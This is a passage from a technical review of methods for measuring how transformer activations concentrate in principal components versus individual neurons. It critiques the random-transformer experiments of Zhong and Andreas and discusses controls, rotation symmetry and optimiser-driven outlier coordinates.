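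$$\sigma^2\left(1 - \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2,$$

although every true eigenvalue is $\sigma^2$. With about as many inputs as neurons, the largest measured eigenvalue is about four times the true variance. A real direction has to stand out from this spread, and at that ratio its true variance must be about twice the noise variance before its eigenvalue separates from the others.

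The following values, for pure noise in 1,024 neurons with $k = 10$, were also calculated for this report. The PC shares come from the Marchenko–Pastur law, and the neuron shares from the sampling error of each neuron's variance.

| Inputs | PC share | Neuron share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Unlimited | 0.98% | 0.98% |

Using too few inputs inflates the PC share much more than the neuron share. With 100 inputs, pure noise has a PC share more than ten times its neuron share, which is the same pattern that subspace selection produces. Noise would reach the 60% in the example only with fewer than 20 inputs, but it could produce a PC share of 15% or 20% much more easily. Zhong and Andreas don't state how many inputs they used.

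These figures assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same text are not, so 10,000 tokens from 20 documents may be equivalent to far fewer independent inputs.

Two checks need only the data already collected. One is to shuffle each neuron's values across inputs, independently of the other neurons, and recompute the PC share. Shuffling keeps each neuron's variance, and so the neuron share, unchanged but destroys the correlations between neurons. Any PC share that remains comes from the limited number of inputs or from a few neurons with large variances. With many inputs, shuffling would reduce the shared signal layer's PC share from 92.5% to 25% and leave the single-neuron signal layer's at 92.5%.

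The other check is to find the top ten components on half of the inputs and measure the share of the variance they explain on each half. The share tends to be too high on the first half, because PCA fits the directions to those inputs, and too low on the second, because directions fitted to one sample are never quite the best for the whole population. If the two shares are close, the researcher has enough inputs.

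The bias has the opposite effect on counts of dimensions, lowering them. By the approximate formula of Chun and colleagues, the participation ratio of this noise would be about 506 when estimated from 1,000 inputs, instead of 1,024.

Averaging can introduce an error that makes activations look less concentrated. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the dimensionality of token representations after averaging each token's state over many contexts. The errors in these averages spread about equally over all directions, adding roughly $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2/m$ to every eigenvalue, where $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ is the variance of a token's state across contexts and $m$ is the number of contexts. These small amounts add up in a wide layer. If ten directions have variance 1 and the other 1,014 have none, adding 0.01 to the variance in every direction reduces the PC share from 100% to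 50% and raises the participation ratio from 10 to about 40.

This makes comparisons between models risky, because the size of the error depends on the model. Across the training runs in *Through the Looking Glass*, $\sigma_{\text{within}}^2$ varied by a factor of 700. It tends to be larger in better models, whose token representations respond more to context, so a better model could look higher-dimensional for this reason alone. *Through the Looking Glass* corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves, averaging each half separately, and computing the participation ratio from the covariance between the two sets of averages. Errors in one half are unrelated to errors in the other, so their products tend to cancel. Individual activations don't have this problem, since a network in evaluation mode normally produces the same activation each time for the same input.

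### Few distinct tokens and positions

The number of distinct tokens and positions limits the rank of the embeddings, however many inputs the researcher collects. In the GPT-2 design that Zhong and Andreas used, an embedding is the sum of a token vector and a position vector. With $V$ distinct tokens and $T$ positions, the differences between token vectors span at most $V - 1$ dimensions, and the differences between position vectors span at most $T - 1$. After centring, the embeddings therefore have a rank of at most $V + T - 2$, however wide the model is.

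The parameter counts that Zhong and Andreas report for their 1,024-neuron models show how many vectors of each kind there were. The last column below gives the embeddings' top-ten PC share if their variance were spread as evenly as the number of vectors allows.

| Task | Token vectors | Position vectors | Maximum rank | Minimum PC share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal addition | 31 | 40 | 69 | 14.5% |
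| Parenthesis balancing | 4 | 80 | 82 | 12.2% |
| Modular addition | 97 | 5 | 100 | 10.0% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 256 | 100 | 354 | 2.8% |

(The count for modular addition is puzzling. The stated modulus is 199, which would require at least 199 token vectors. The maximum rank would then be 202 and the minimum PC share 5.0%.)

Without the limit, the minimum would be 0.98% in every row. The real figures are likely to be well above the minimum even before training, because some vectors occur far more often than others in the inputs. In parenthesis balancing, nearly every token is an opening or a closing bracket. Suppose the two are equally common and evenly spread over 60 positions, and all the vectors are random and of similar length. The single direction that separates the two brackets then holds about a third of the variance. Adding the nine largest components of the position vectors brings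 the top-ten PC share to about 47% before any training.

The limit is strict only for the embeddings. Later layers can use more dimensions, because attention combines tokens differently in every sequence and the MLPs are nonlinear. But each block adds its output to the residual stream, which still contains the embedding, so some of the concentration may persist in later layers. The limit doesn't matter for language modelling and memorisation, the other two tasks for which Zhong and Andreas report shares, because those models had more token vectors than dimensions. The language models had 10,000 token vectors and a width of 512, and the memorisation models had 1,024 distinct input tokens and a width of 128.

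Ratzon and Barak avoided the related problem of inputs that already resemble one another. They trained a network to predict where an agent would end up after a move. In their simplest experiments, they represented each location by a one-hot vector, so the inputs for neighbouring locations were no more similar than those for distant ones. Any map-like arrangement in the hidden activations therefore had to come from learning the task.

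### The same network before training

Calculations like these depend on simplifying assumptions, and it is often easier to measure the shares in an untrained network. The researcher builds the same architecture with fresh random weights, gives it the same inputs, and computes both shares at the same places. Any concentration in this network comes from the inputs, the architecture or the initial weights, not from training.

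Delisle and Tan compared PC1's share of the variance in trained and untrained versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 neurons in its residual stream. They used 65,705 activations from 88 articles and three sets of random weights. PC1 held roughly 4–5% of the variance at every layer of the untrained networks and up to 93% in the trained one, so its large share in this model came from training.

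An even spread over 768 directions would give PC1 0.13% of the variance. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the limited number of inputs would raise this to only about 0.16% if the inputs were independent. PC1's share in the untrained networks was around 30 times that. Common words are a likely cause. When token vectors are random and nearly at right angles, a token that makes up 5% of the text gives one direction close to 5% of the variance. A researcher who compared a trained network only with the even spread would therefore attribute to training some concentration that was present before it.

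Zhong and Andreas compared fully trained transformers with what they call random transformers, whose embedding and unembedding are trained. They report no measurements from before training, so their shares can show that activations are concentrated after training, but not how much of that concentration training produced. They claim that training the embeddings steers activations into low-dimensional subspaces, and testing this requires the same shares measured before training.

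An untrained control works best with the same initialisation scheme as the trained network and with several random seeds, to show how much the starting values vary. This control doesn't separate the effects of learning a particular task from those of training in general. For that, one could train the same network on random labels, as Li and colleagues did when they studied per-input sparsity.

### A checklist of controls

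- Compare the neuron share with $k/d$. This rules out mistaking the minimum for a finding, which is easiest to do in narrow layers.
- Give the measured component variances 100 random orientations. If the neuron share is above nearly all the results, this rules out luck as the reason.
- Shuffle each neuron's values among the inputs. If the PC share falls sharply, this rules out a shortage of inputs or a few high-variance neurons as its main source.
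- Find the components on half of the inputs and test them on the other half. Close agreement rules out directions that only suit one sample.
- Count the distinct tokens and positions. If $V + T - 2$ is well above the width, this rules out a cap on the rank of the embeddings, though not the effect of very common tokens.
- Measure the same architecture untrained, on the same inputs and with several seeds. If its shares are much lower, this rules out the inputs, the architecture and the initial weights as a sufficient explanation.

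## The random-transformer experiment

Trained transformers carry out recognisable procedures for tasks such as arithmetic. Zhong and Andreas asked whether the architecture merely makes these procedures easy to learn, or whether a transformer with random weights already contains them and training only has to find a way to reach them. To test the second idea, they froze a network's inner layers at their random starting values and trained only the parts that encode inputs and read off outputs. If such a network learns to add, the frozen layers must already compute something that amounts to addition under a suitable encoding. Zhong and Andreas proposed subspace selection to explain why this works.

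### Training only the embeddings

Most models follow the GPT-2 design, with two blocks and a width of 1,024. In a random transformer, training changes only the token vectors, the position vectors and the unembedding. The attention, MLP and normalisation weights keep their starting values. Nearly all frozen weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, or 0.01 in the MLPs of a two-block model.

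The model has 25.2 million frozen parameters. In the parenthesis-balancing task, which has only four tokens, training adjusts about 90,000 others, or 0.36% of the total.

There were four algorithmic tasks:

- In modular addition, the model receives two numbers from 0 to 198 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. It trains on 95% of the possible pairs, and the test uses the rest.
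- In needle-in-a-haystack, the model reads up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one marker again, and outputs the value that went with it.
- In decimal addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers, with all the digits in reverse order so that the units come first.
- In parenthesis balancing, it judges whether a sequence of up to 60 brackets is balanced. Zhong and Andreas swapped or flipped brackets in many of the sequences, because random sequences are too easy to reject.

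The table gives the median test accuracy over ten random initialisations, for two widths.

| Task | Random, 1,024 | Fully trained, 1,024 | Random, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 100% |

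At width 1,024, the random transformers solve all four tasks. The fully trained model falls short on the parentheses task, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to poorly chosen training settings. Scores in the nineties mean little on that task, because a transformer whose attention is only a running sum over earlier tokens reaches 97.3%. The same transformer reaches only 17.7% on needle-in-a-haystack and 26.4% on decimal addition.

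At width 16, the random transformers fail, while fully trained transformers solve the parentheses task and nearly solve modular addition. A random transformer therefore needs far more width than the task requires.

Test accuracy depends heavily on how the inputs are encoded. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, test accuracy was 0.4% on modular addition and 27.3% on decimal addition. Training the embeddings without the unembedding gave 100% on every task except modular addition, where test accuracy was 1.2%. With random position vectors and everything else as before, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 48.5%.

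The trained random transformers also resemble fully trained ones internally. In one needle-in-a-haystack model, a first-layer attention head links each value to its marker, and a second-layer head links the final marker to the matching value. In modular addition, the vectors for the numbers form a circle when plotted on two of their principal components.

Random transformers did much worse at tasks that require storing a lot of information. In the memorisation task, the model learns a random value for each of 262,144 pairs of numbers. At width 128, the fully trained transformer got 80.5% of the values right, and the random transformer, with only its embeddings trained, got 4.5%. The random transformer also stored less information per trained parameter (0.41 bits against 2.88), so having fewer trained parameters doesn't alone explain the gap.

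For language modelling, Zhong and Andreas used TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories. A random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training (lower is better). The random transformer performed about as well as a fully trained model of width 32, and its stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

### The measured shares

The table shows the top-ten shares that Zhong and Andreas measured in these models. Each cell gives the median PC share, then the median neuron share, in percent. The memorisation models have 128 neurons and the others have 1,024.

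| Task | Training | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Full | 42.0 / 3.8 | 21.5 / 1.6 | 13.8 / 3.4 |
| | Random | 72.9 / 2.8 | 63.6 / 3.3 | 44.7 / 2.9 |
| Decimal addition | Full | 45.3 / 1.7 | 87.0 / 3.3 | 87.3 / 2.6 |
| | Random | 55.1 / 2.0 | 72.7 / 3.9 | 63.5 / 2.8 |
| Needle-in-a-haystack | Full | 35.5 / 1.5 | 83.5 / 5.2 | 47.7 / 2.8 |
| | Random | 31.3 / 1.8 | 30.0 / 1.8 | 21.5 / 1.6 |
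| Parenthesis balancing | Full | 72.0 / 2.9 | 99.4 / 7.8 | 98.2 / 18.0 |
| | Random | 74.9 / 4.9 | 85.8 / 4.0 | 80.9 / 3.7 |
| Memorisation | Full | 15.0 / 10.2 | 25.3 / 12.2 | 23.4 / 10.5 |
| | Random | 27.5 / 9.9 | 27.5 / 9.8 | 24.7 / 9.7 |

In the random transformer for modular addition, the top ten principal components account for 63.6% of the variance at layer 1, while the ten most variable neurons account for 3.3%. Most of the results on the algorithmic tasks are similar, and Zhong and Andreas conclude that both kinds of model show subspace selection without sparsification on these tasks.

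Fully trained transformers also concentrate their activations in a few principal components. After layers 1 and 2, their top ten components explain a larger share of the variance than those of random transformers in three of the four algorithmic tasks. The exception is modular addition, where the fully trained model's share at layer 2 is only 13.8%, which is weak subspace selection by this measure.

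The memorisation figures should be compared with a different minimum, which is 7.8% for 128 neurons. The PC shares of 15.0% to 27.5% are only about two to three and a half times that. Zhong and Andreas write that random transformers are much more concentrated than fully trained ones on this task, and they link this to the random transformers' worse performance. But the difference is large only at the embedding (27.5% against 15.0%). It is about two percentage points at layer 1 and about one at layer 2.

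They repeated the measurement at width 512 on three of the algorithmic tasks and say the top directions generally explain more of the variance in narrower models. That holds in 11 of the 18 comparisons, including seven of the nine for random transformers. Embeddings can be concentrated even when training contributes little. In the fully trained parentheses model of width 512, for example, they have a PC share of 47.5%, close to the previous section's estimate for untrained embeddings.

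### Comparing the neuron shares with chance

For 1,024 neurons, the previous section put the average neuron share under random orientation between 0.98% and 8.2%, and knowing the PC share narrows this range. The highest average arises when a single component holds nearly all of the PC share $P$ and the rest of the variance is evenly spread:

$$\text{ceiling} \approx P\,S_1 + (1-P)\,\frac{k}{d}.$$

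Here $S_1$ is the average neuron share for one randomly oriented component. It is 8.2% at width 1,024, 14% at width 512 and 37% at width 128. For the random transformer at layer 1 of modular addition, the ceiling is $0.636 \times 8.2\% + 0.364 \times 0.98\% \approx 5.6\%$. The measured 3.3% is below this ceiling, so it needs no special explanation.

Of the 24 neuron shares for algorithmic tasks at width 1,024, 22 are below their ceilings. All 18 shares at width 512 and all six for memorisation are also below theirs. Both exceptions come from layer 2 of fully trained models. In one of them, modular addition, ten neurons hold 3.4% of the variance, against a ceiling of 2.0%. This is more alignment than chance would produce, but far too little to count as sparsification.

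The other exception is parenthesis balancing, where ten of the 1,024 neurons hold 18.0% of the variance, against a ceiling of 8.1%. This makes "no sparsification" less certain for this model. It may be a quirk of these training runs, though, because their median accuracy was only 92.3%, and at width 512 the corresponding neuron share is 9.4%, below the ceiling of 14%.

Language modelling departs from chance much more clearly. These models have four layers and a width of 512.

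| Place | Random: PC / neuron share | Full: PC / neuron share | Neuron-share ceiling, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 43.0% / 3.3% | 29.5% / 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Layer 1 | 30.2% / 2.9% | 27.3% / 16.4% | 5.2% |
| Layer 2 | 31.8% / 2.8% | 24.3% / 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Layer 3 | 32.1% / 2.9% | 23.2% / 13.9% | 4.7% |
| Layer 4 | 31.7% / 2.9% | 17.6% / 5.9% | 4.1% |

The fully trained model exceeds its ceiling at every layer, by a factor of about three at layers 1 to 3. At layer 1, its ten most variable neurons hold 16.4% of the variance, while the top ten principal components hold 27.3%, the most that any ten directions could. The neurons therefore hold 60% as much variance as the principal components, compared with about 10% in the random transformer. Zhong and Andreas deny sparsification only for the algorithmic tasks, and extending that claim to this model would be a mistake. But the model isn't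 fully sparsified, since about 84% or more of the variance lies outside the top ten neurons at every layer.

All 29 neuron shares that Zhong and Andreas report for random transformers are below their ceilings. This is roughly what one would expect from their design. The frozen weights are drawn at random and favour no particular neuron, so activity could line up with neurons only if training the embeddings caused it to. The low neuron shares rule that out, but they are little evidence of how a random transformer computes. The seven departures from chance all occur in fully trained models, where training could also change the inner weights.

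### Imitating a small transformer

If random transformers work by finding low-dimensional subspaces, they should fail at tasks that need many dimensions. Zhong and Andreas tested this prediction with a task called circuit imitation. They generated a small random "target" transformer with three layers, two attention heads and a vocabulary of 512 tokens, and varied its width from 4 to 128. They then trained a larger random transformer, again changing only its embeddings and unembedding, to match the target's next-token probabilities on random sequences of 40 tokens. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ.

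A small random transformer with ordinary initial weights gives nearly the same output for every input, which would make it too easy a target to imitate. The researchers therefore enlarged the target's weights, by a factor of 20 in the MLPs, and checked that its outputs varied between inputs.

The random transformers imitated narrow targets well, but their error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 to 32. Fully trained models imitated the wider targets much better. Zhong and Andreas suggest that random transformers may be able to learn only computations that fit in a low-dimensional subspace.

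The test supports this, but widening the target also adds weights. The number of weights in a transformer's blocks grows with the square of its width, so a target of width 32 has about seven times as many as one of width 12. The imitator has to fit all of this information into its embeddings and unembedding, and the memorisation results show that random transformers store information poorly. The extra weights could therefore produce the same rise in error. A fairer comparison would hold the number of target weights roughly constant while changing the width, for example by making the narrow targets deeper.

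### How little working space the tasks need

The other half of the explanation is that the algorithmic tasks should fit in a few dimensions. In an appendix, Zhong and Andreas informally define a task's intermediate complexity as the smallest width at which a network can succeed at it. They also sketch a small two-layer transformer for each task.

Parenthesis balancing is the easiest task to follow. Each opening bracket counts as 1 and each closing bracket as −1, and $x_i$ is the running total after $i$ brackets. A sequence of $n$ brackets is balanced if $x_n = 0$ and the total never drops below zero. For "(())" the totals are 1, 2, 1, 0. For "())(" they are 1, 0, −1, 0, so the sequence is unbalanced. The total falls to −1 because the second closing bracket has no opening bracket left to match.

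Attention computes weighted averages, not sums, so the first layer obtains $x_i/i$ instead of $x_i$ by giving equal weight to all the brackets so far. Only the sign matters, and it is the same for both. The averages are 1, 1, ⅓, 0 for the first example and 1, 0, −⅓, 0 for the second.

In the second layer, the last position looks for the smallest average. It gives position $i$ the attention score

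$$T\left(-\frac{x_i}{i} + \varepsilon i\right),$$

where $T$ is large, so that nearly all the attention goes to the highest score, and $\varepsilon$ is small, so that position only breaks ties in favour of later brackets. In "(())" the smallest average is the 0 at the end, so the last position attends to itself. In "())(" it attends to position 3. The MLP then checks two things: whether the attended position was the last one, and whether the average there was 0. If both hold, the sequence is balanced.

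Balancing brackets takes only a few numbers per token (its bracket, its position, the average and what attention retrieved), regardless of the sequence length or network width. The six dimensions for modular addition come from three copies of a known two-dimensional algorithm. Decimal addition also needs a fixed number of dimensions, which Zhong and Andreas don't try to minimise. The bound for needle-in-a-haystack grows with the vocabulary, since the network has to distinguish all the symbols.

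The results at width 16 fit this fairly well. Fully trained transformers of that width succeed on parentheses and nearly succeed on modular addition, but reach only 12.0% on needle-in-a-haystack, the task with the largest bound. In random transformers of width 1,024, needle-in-a-haystack also has the lowest PC shares.

But the constructions use weights chosen by hand, and some are extreme. For 60 brackets, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about 1/900 so that the tie-break can't hide a dip below zero. Two tied positions may be only two places apart, so with $\varepsilon$ this small, $T$ must be in the thousands for the later one to be clearly selected. The construction for decimal addition uses position vectors with entries as large as $10^{10}$. The appendix therefore shows that a low-dimensional solution exists, but not that a frozen random transformer contains it or that training finds it.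 For modular addition, Zhong and Andreas themselves say the trained random transformer more closely resembles an algorithm other than the one in their construction.

### What the experiment leaves open

Zhong and Andreas conclude that training the embeddings steers a transformer's activity into low-dimensional subspaces where the frozen layers already perform the task. They argue that some abilities exist in transformers before any training, and that bringing them out requires neither training the inner layers nor pruning. If so, researchers who inspect a network's weights but not its behaviour on real data may learn little about what it does.

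The experiment looked only for linear subspaces, and the paper lists several other limits. The models tested cover a small part of the range of sizes and designs, and the trends may change in larger ones. The paper also leaves open whether full training develops the same mechanisms or quite different ones. It suggests trying interpretability methods on random transformers, which *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) has since done with SAEs.

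The most important missing control is the same measurement before training, especially for the embeddings. In Pythia-160M, PC1's large share at the inner layers came from training. At the embedding, however, Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share was 5.0% after training and 4.5–4.9% in untrained copies.

The tables also omit any measure of how much the ten runs differed, and the variances of the individual components, which would give exact chance values in place of the ceilings above. Zhong and Andreas describe the trained models' subspaces as sufficient for the tasks, based on hand-built constructions rather than tests of the subspaces themselves. A direct test would keep only the top components of a trained model's activations and check whether the model still gets the answers right. The preprint and the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings version give the same shares for the main experiments.

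*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares 12 single-layer transformers that learned the same four-state random process from different starting weights. A method that weights each direction's variance by its effect on the output selected three directions in each model. Removing them reduced accuracy to chance, while removing three random directions left it unchanged. The similarity between models, measured by the third canonical correlation (1 for subspaces that match completely), was 0.95 for the selected subspaces and 0.16 for random ones. The same method gave 0.45 in untrained models, so a comparison with random subspaces alone would have overstated the effect of training.

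### Repetitions and explanations

At least one close repetition has reproduced the basic result. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) trained only the embeddings and unembedding of a random transformer of width 1,024 on parenthesis balancing with at most 60 brackets. With residual connections and layer normalisation but no MLPs, the random transformer scored 100%, and a fully trained version scored 93.0%. Both figures are close to those of Zhong and Andreas. On a harder retrieval task requiring one to four successive look-ups, the random transformers scored between 86% and 96%, and fully trained ones scored 100%.

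Liu and colleagues also prove that such networks are very flexible. Consider transformers that consist only of attention, with $H \geq 2$ heads in each of $L$ layers. A random one that is wide enough can reproduce any smaller one exactly, with probability 1, given the right embedding. If the smaller network has width $d_{\text{in}}$ and its heads have dimension $d$, a sufficient width is

$$\frac{2H(H^L - 1)}{H - 1}\,d + H^L d_{\text{in}}.$$

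The proof matches every route that information can take through the heads, and there are $H^L$ of them.

This suggests why activity might stay in a subspace. The embedding is a linear map from $d_{\text{in}}$ dimensions, so the starting activations span at most $d_{\text{in}}$ dimensions of the wide network. Each attention layer can multiply that number by at most $H$. The parentheses model without residual connections has four heads, two layers and four tokens. Its activations can therefore span at most 4 of the 1,024 dimensions at the start and 64 at the end.

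Liu and colleagues also built a version by hand, with frozen weights that are all 0 or 1. Its 64 final dimensions are 64 individual neurons, and the other 960 are always zero. This version also reached 100% on parentheses. The same task can therefore be solved in a small set of neurons or in a subspace spread over all of them, depending on the frozen weights. We can't predict which from the fact that the task is solvable in few dimensions.

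The formula also suggests that the number of routes through the heads may matter in circuit imitation, as well as the number of dimensions. For targets with two heads and three layers, the sufficient width is 22 times the target's width, or 66 times with residual connections. The theory can't predict where the error should rise, because a smaller width might be enough and the theory doesn't cover the standard layer normalisation and MLPs that Zhong and Andreas used.

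Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, attribute subspace selection to representation collapse, in which the activations of different tokens become increasingly similar as they pass through random layers. They connect it with the fact that random transformers tend to get worse with depth. Zhong and Andreas likewise found that two-layer random transformers modelled language better than four-layer ones. If this explanation is right, much of the concentration would come from the architecture and the random weights, and it should also appear in an untrained control.

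The published shares give this little support. If collapse concentrated the variance layer by layer, the PC share should rise with depth. In the random transformers, the share falls from layer 1 to layer 2 on all four algorithmic tasks and on memorisation, and in the language model it stays close to 32% from layer 2 to layer 4. But two to four layers may be too few for collapse to show. And if the tokens within each input become alike while different inputs stay distinct, shares computed across many inputs may not reveal the collapse.

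Dong and colleagues also show that the four tasks differ in how well they test what random attention can do. They replaced attention with a fixed random mixing of positions that ignores token content, and trained the rest of the network. This model scored 100% on decimal and modular addition and 96.2% on parentheses, but only 11.2% on retrieval, their version of needle-in-a-haystack. When attention depended on content but used frozen random query and key weights, the retrieval score was 97.0%. The experiment does not repeat embedding-only training, because they also trained the MLPs, but it suggests that success at needle-in-a-haystack is the best evidence that random transformers contain a useful attention mechanism.

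Bektursun (2026) reports a less favourable result in *Borrowed Geometry*, after training a thin linear interface around a frozen random transformer with six layers and a width of 5,376. On binary addition it got 38% of the bits wrong, compared with 21% for a frozen slice of a pretrained language model and 50% for guessing. On predicting a simple cellular automaton it barely beat guessing. This shows that width alone doesn't guarantee success, but it doesn't contradict Zhong and Andreas's result, because the interface, tasks and training all differ from theirs and Bektursun used only two sets of random weights.

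In a related result, Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that a single random attention layer can approximate any function in a broad smooth class if suitable vectors are placed before its input. Like the theorem of Liu and colleagues, this shows that the right input exists but leaves open whether ordinary training would find it.

Zhong and Andreas measured the embeddings and the output of each layer, although Liu and colleagues describe the 2024 finding as one about neurons in the MLP layers. Zhong and Andreas report no shares for the MLP hidden activations, where neurons are more natural units and the two shares could look quite different.

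## How the result depends on the part of the network measured

Zhong and Andreas measured activations in the residual stream. This choice nearly determines the neuron share in advance, because the architecture doesn't favor any particular set of axes for the stream.

### Rotating the residual stream

A block reads the residual stream $h$ by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to the stream by adding the output of another matrix. Let $A$ be any reading matrix (the MLP's $W_1$ is one) and $B$ any writing matrix (such as $W_2$). The embedding $E$ also writes, and the unembedding $U$ also reads. Now take any rotation $R$, so that $R^\top R = I$, and replace all of these matrices:

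$$A \to A R^\top, \qquad U \to U R^\top, \qquad B \to R B, \qquad E \to R E.$$

The stream now starts at $Rh$ instead of $h$. The first block computes $A R^\top R h = A h$, so nothing inside it changes. Its output is multiplied by $R$, and so is the new sum. Every later block works the same way, and the unembedding undoes the rotation. The network's outputs are identical, but every residual activation has been rotated.

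RMSNorm divides $h$ by the root mean square of its entries, which rotation doesn't change, and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale. Those scales treat coordinates differently, but we can fold them into the reading matrix that follows and then rotate. LayerNorm also subtracts the average over the coordinates. Every layer that reads $h$ subtracts this average first, so we can remove it from everything the network writes to $h$, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

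Rotation turns the covariance matrix $C$ into $R C R^\top$. The eigenvalues stay the same, and so does the PC share. The diagonal entries change, and by the Schur–Horn theorem a suitable rotation can give any neuron share from the minimum $k/d$ up to the PC share. Someone could rotate the random transformer for modular addition so that ten neurons held about 63.6% of the layer-1 variance instead of 3.3%, and it would still give the same answer to every problem. (One rotation has to serve the whole stream, because all the blocks add to the same sum. Lining the neurons up with the components at one layer may therefore leave them out of line at another.)

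Such rotations also work in practice. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied random rotations to a trained model with a loss of about 3.02, and the loss changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotated Llama 2 models to remove unusually large coordinates, which makes the numbers easier to store in 4 bits.

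A random transformer's frozen weights favour no particular neuron, because rotating a matrix of independent normal weights gives another that was equally likely. If the embeddings are initialised the same way and trained with plain gradient descent, training doesn't favour any neuron either. The average neuron share must then equal the random-orientation value, whatever procedure the network learns. LayerNorm doesn't change this, because the one direction it singles out weights all neurons equally. A low neuron share in the residual stream of a random transformer is therefore almost guaranteed, unless the optimiser treats coordinates separately.

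### Where the axes are fixed

An elementwise nonlinearity breaks the rotational symmetry. Suppose the inputs to two ReLU neurons are $(1, -1)$. ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$, and rotating that by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. If we rotate first, the inputs become $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the two orders give different results, changing the surrounding matrices cannot compensate for a general rotation. It can still compensate for reordering the neurons or rescaling each by a positive factor.

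The neuron share of MLP hidden activations therefore describes something about the network's computation, except for the problem of arbitrary scale. Gated MLPs have that problem too. In $W_d\big((W_u x)\odot\sigma(W_g x)\big)$, we can multiply one row of $W_u$ by 10 and divide the matching column of $W_d$ by 10 without changing the output, whatever $\sigma$ is. One remedy is to weight each neuron's variance by its outgoing weights:

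$$\tilde s_j = \|w_j\|^2\, C_{jj},$$

where $w_j$ is the column of $W_2$ or $W_d$ that neuron $j$ multiplies. This is the variance that the neuron would give the MLP output on its own. Rescaling a neuron changes the two factors by opposite amounts, so a neuron share computed from $\tilde s_j$ stays put.

Attention falls in between. Each head produces a short vector, and the output matrix $W^O$ combines these vectors. We can rotate the coordinates within one head and undo the rotation in $W^O$, but we can't mix coordinates from different heads, because each head has its own attention pattern. The natural units at this point in the network are therefore whole heads.

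### Why residual-stream coordinates become special anyway

In transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream often have much larger values than the rest. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in a test batch. If training respected the rotation symmetry, a large feature would normally spread over many coordinates.

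Kurtosis measures concentration in a few neurons without requiring a threshold. For one token, it is the average fourth power of the deviations of the activation's $d$ entries from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If the features point in random directions, the entries look normally distributed and the kurtosis is about 3. One dominant entry raises it towards $d$. The trained model's values were far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations reduced them to almost exactly 3.

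Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. They replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single scale for all coordinates, but the outliers remained. They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation for every layer, and the other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both learned about as well as the original, so transformers don't need special coordinates. The residual stream's kurtosis was close to 3 in both models. But in the shared-rotation model, the activations were still just as heavy-tailed in the axes that the layers used for computing. With separate rotations, only slight tails remained. The layers seem to produce the alignment jointly, by all working in the same axes.

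The most likely remaining cause was the optimiser. Adam, which is used to train most transformers, keeps running averages $m$ of each parameter's gradient and $v$ of its square, and moves the parameter by $\eta\, m/(\sqrt v + \varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the first gradient for two parameters is $(5, 0)$, Adam's first step has length $\eta$. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(3.5, 3.5)$ and the step is about 1.4 times as long. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both sets of axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam performs worse as random rotations mix larger groups of parameters, although some rotations do no harm or even help.

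Elhage and colleagues didn't claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested whether it was by training GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters with different optimisers. Their own optimiser, OrthoAdam, rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the resulting step back. They also modified the attention softmax so that a head can attend to nothing.

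| Optimiser | Normalisation scale | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Single | Modified | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Single | Modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | Modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | Single | Modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | Modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Per coordinate (RMSNorm) | Modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Per coordinate (LayerNorm) | Modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |
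| OrthoAdam | Single | Ordinary | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The two SGD (stochastic gradient descent) models trained eight times as long as the others. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause, and the first five rows support that. But the last three rows show that Adam isn't the only sufficient cause, because per-coordinate scales bring the outliers back even with OrthoAdam. This doesn't contradict Elhage and colleagues, who changed the normalisation while keeping Adam, or the rotation argument, which concerns what a finished network computes. Folding the scales into the next matrix leaves that computation unchanged, but training updates each scale using only its own coordinate.

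The ordinary softmax mostly affects the first token. In longer runs with OrthoAdam and an ordinary softmax, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 446 at the first token and 20 at the other positions. Such extreme values at a few positions are the massive activations that can dominate PC1.

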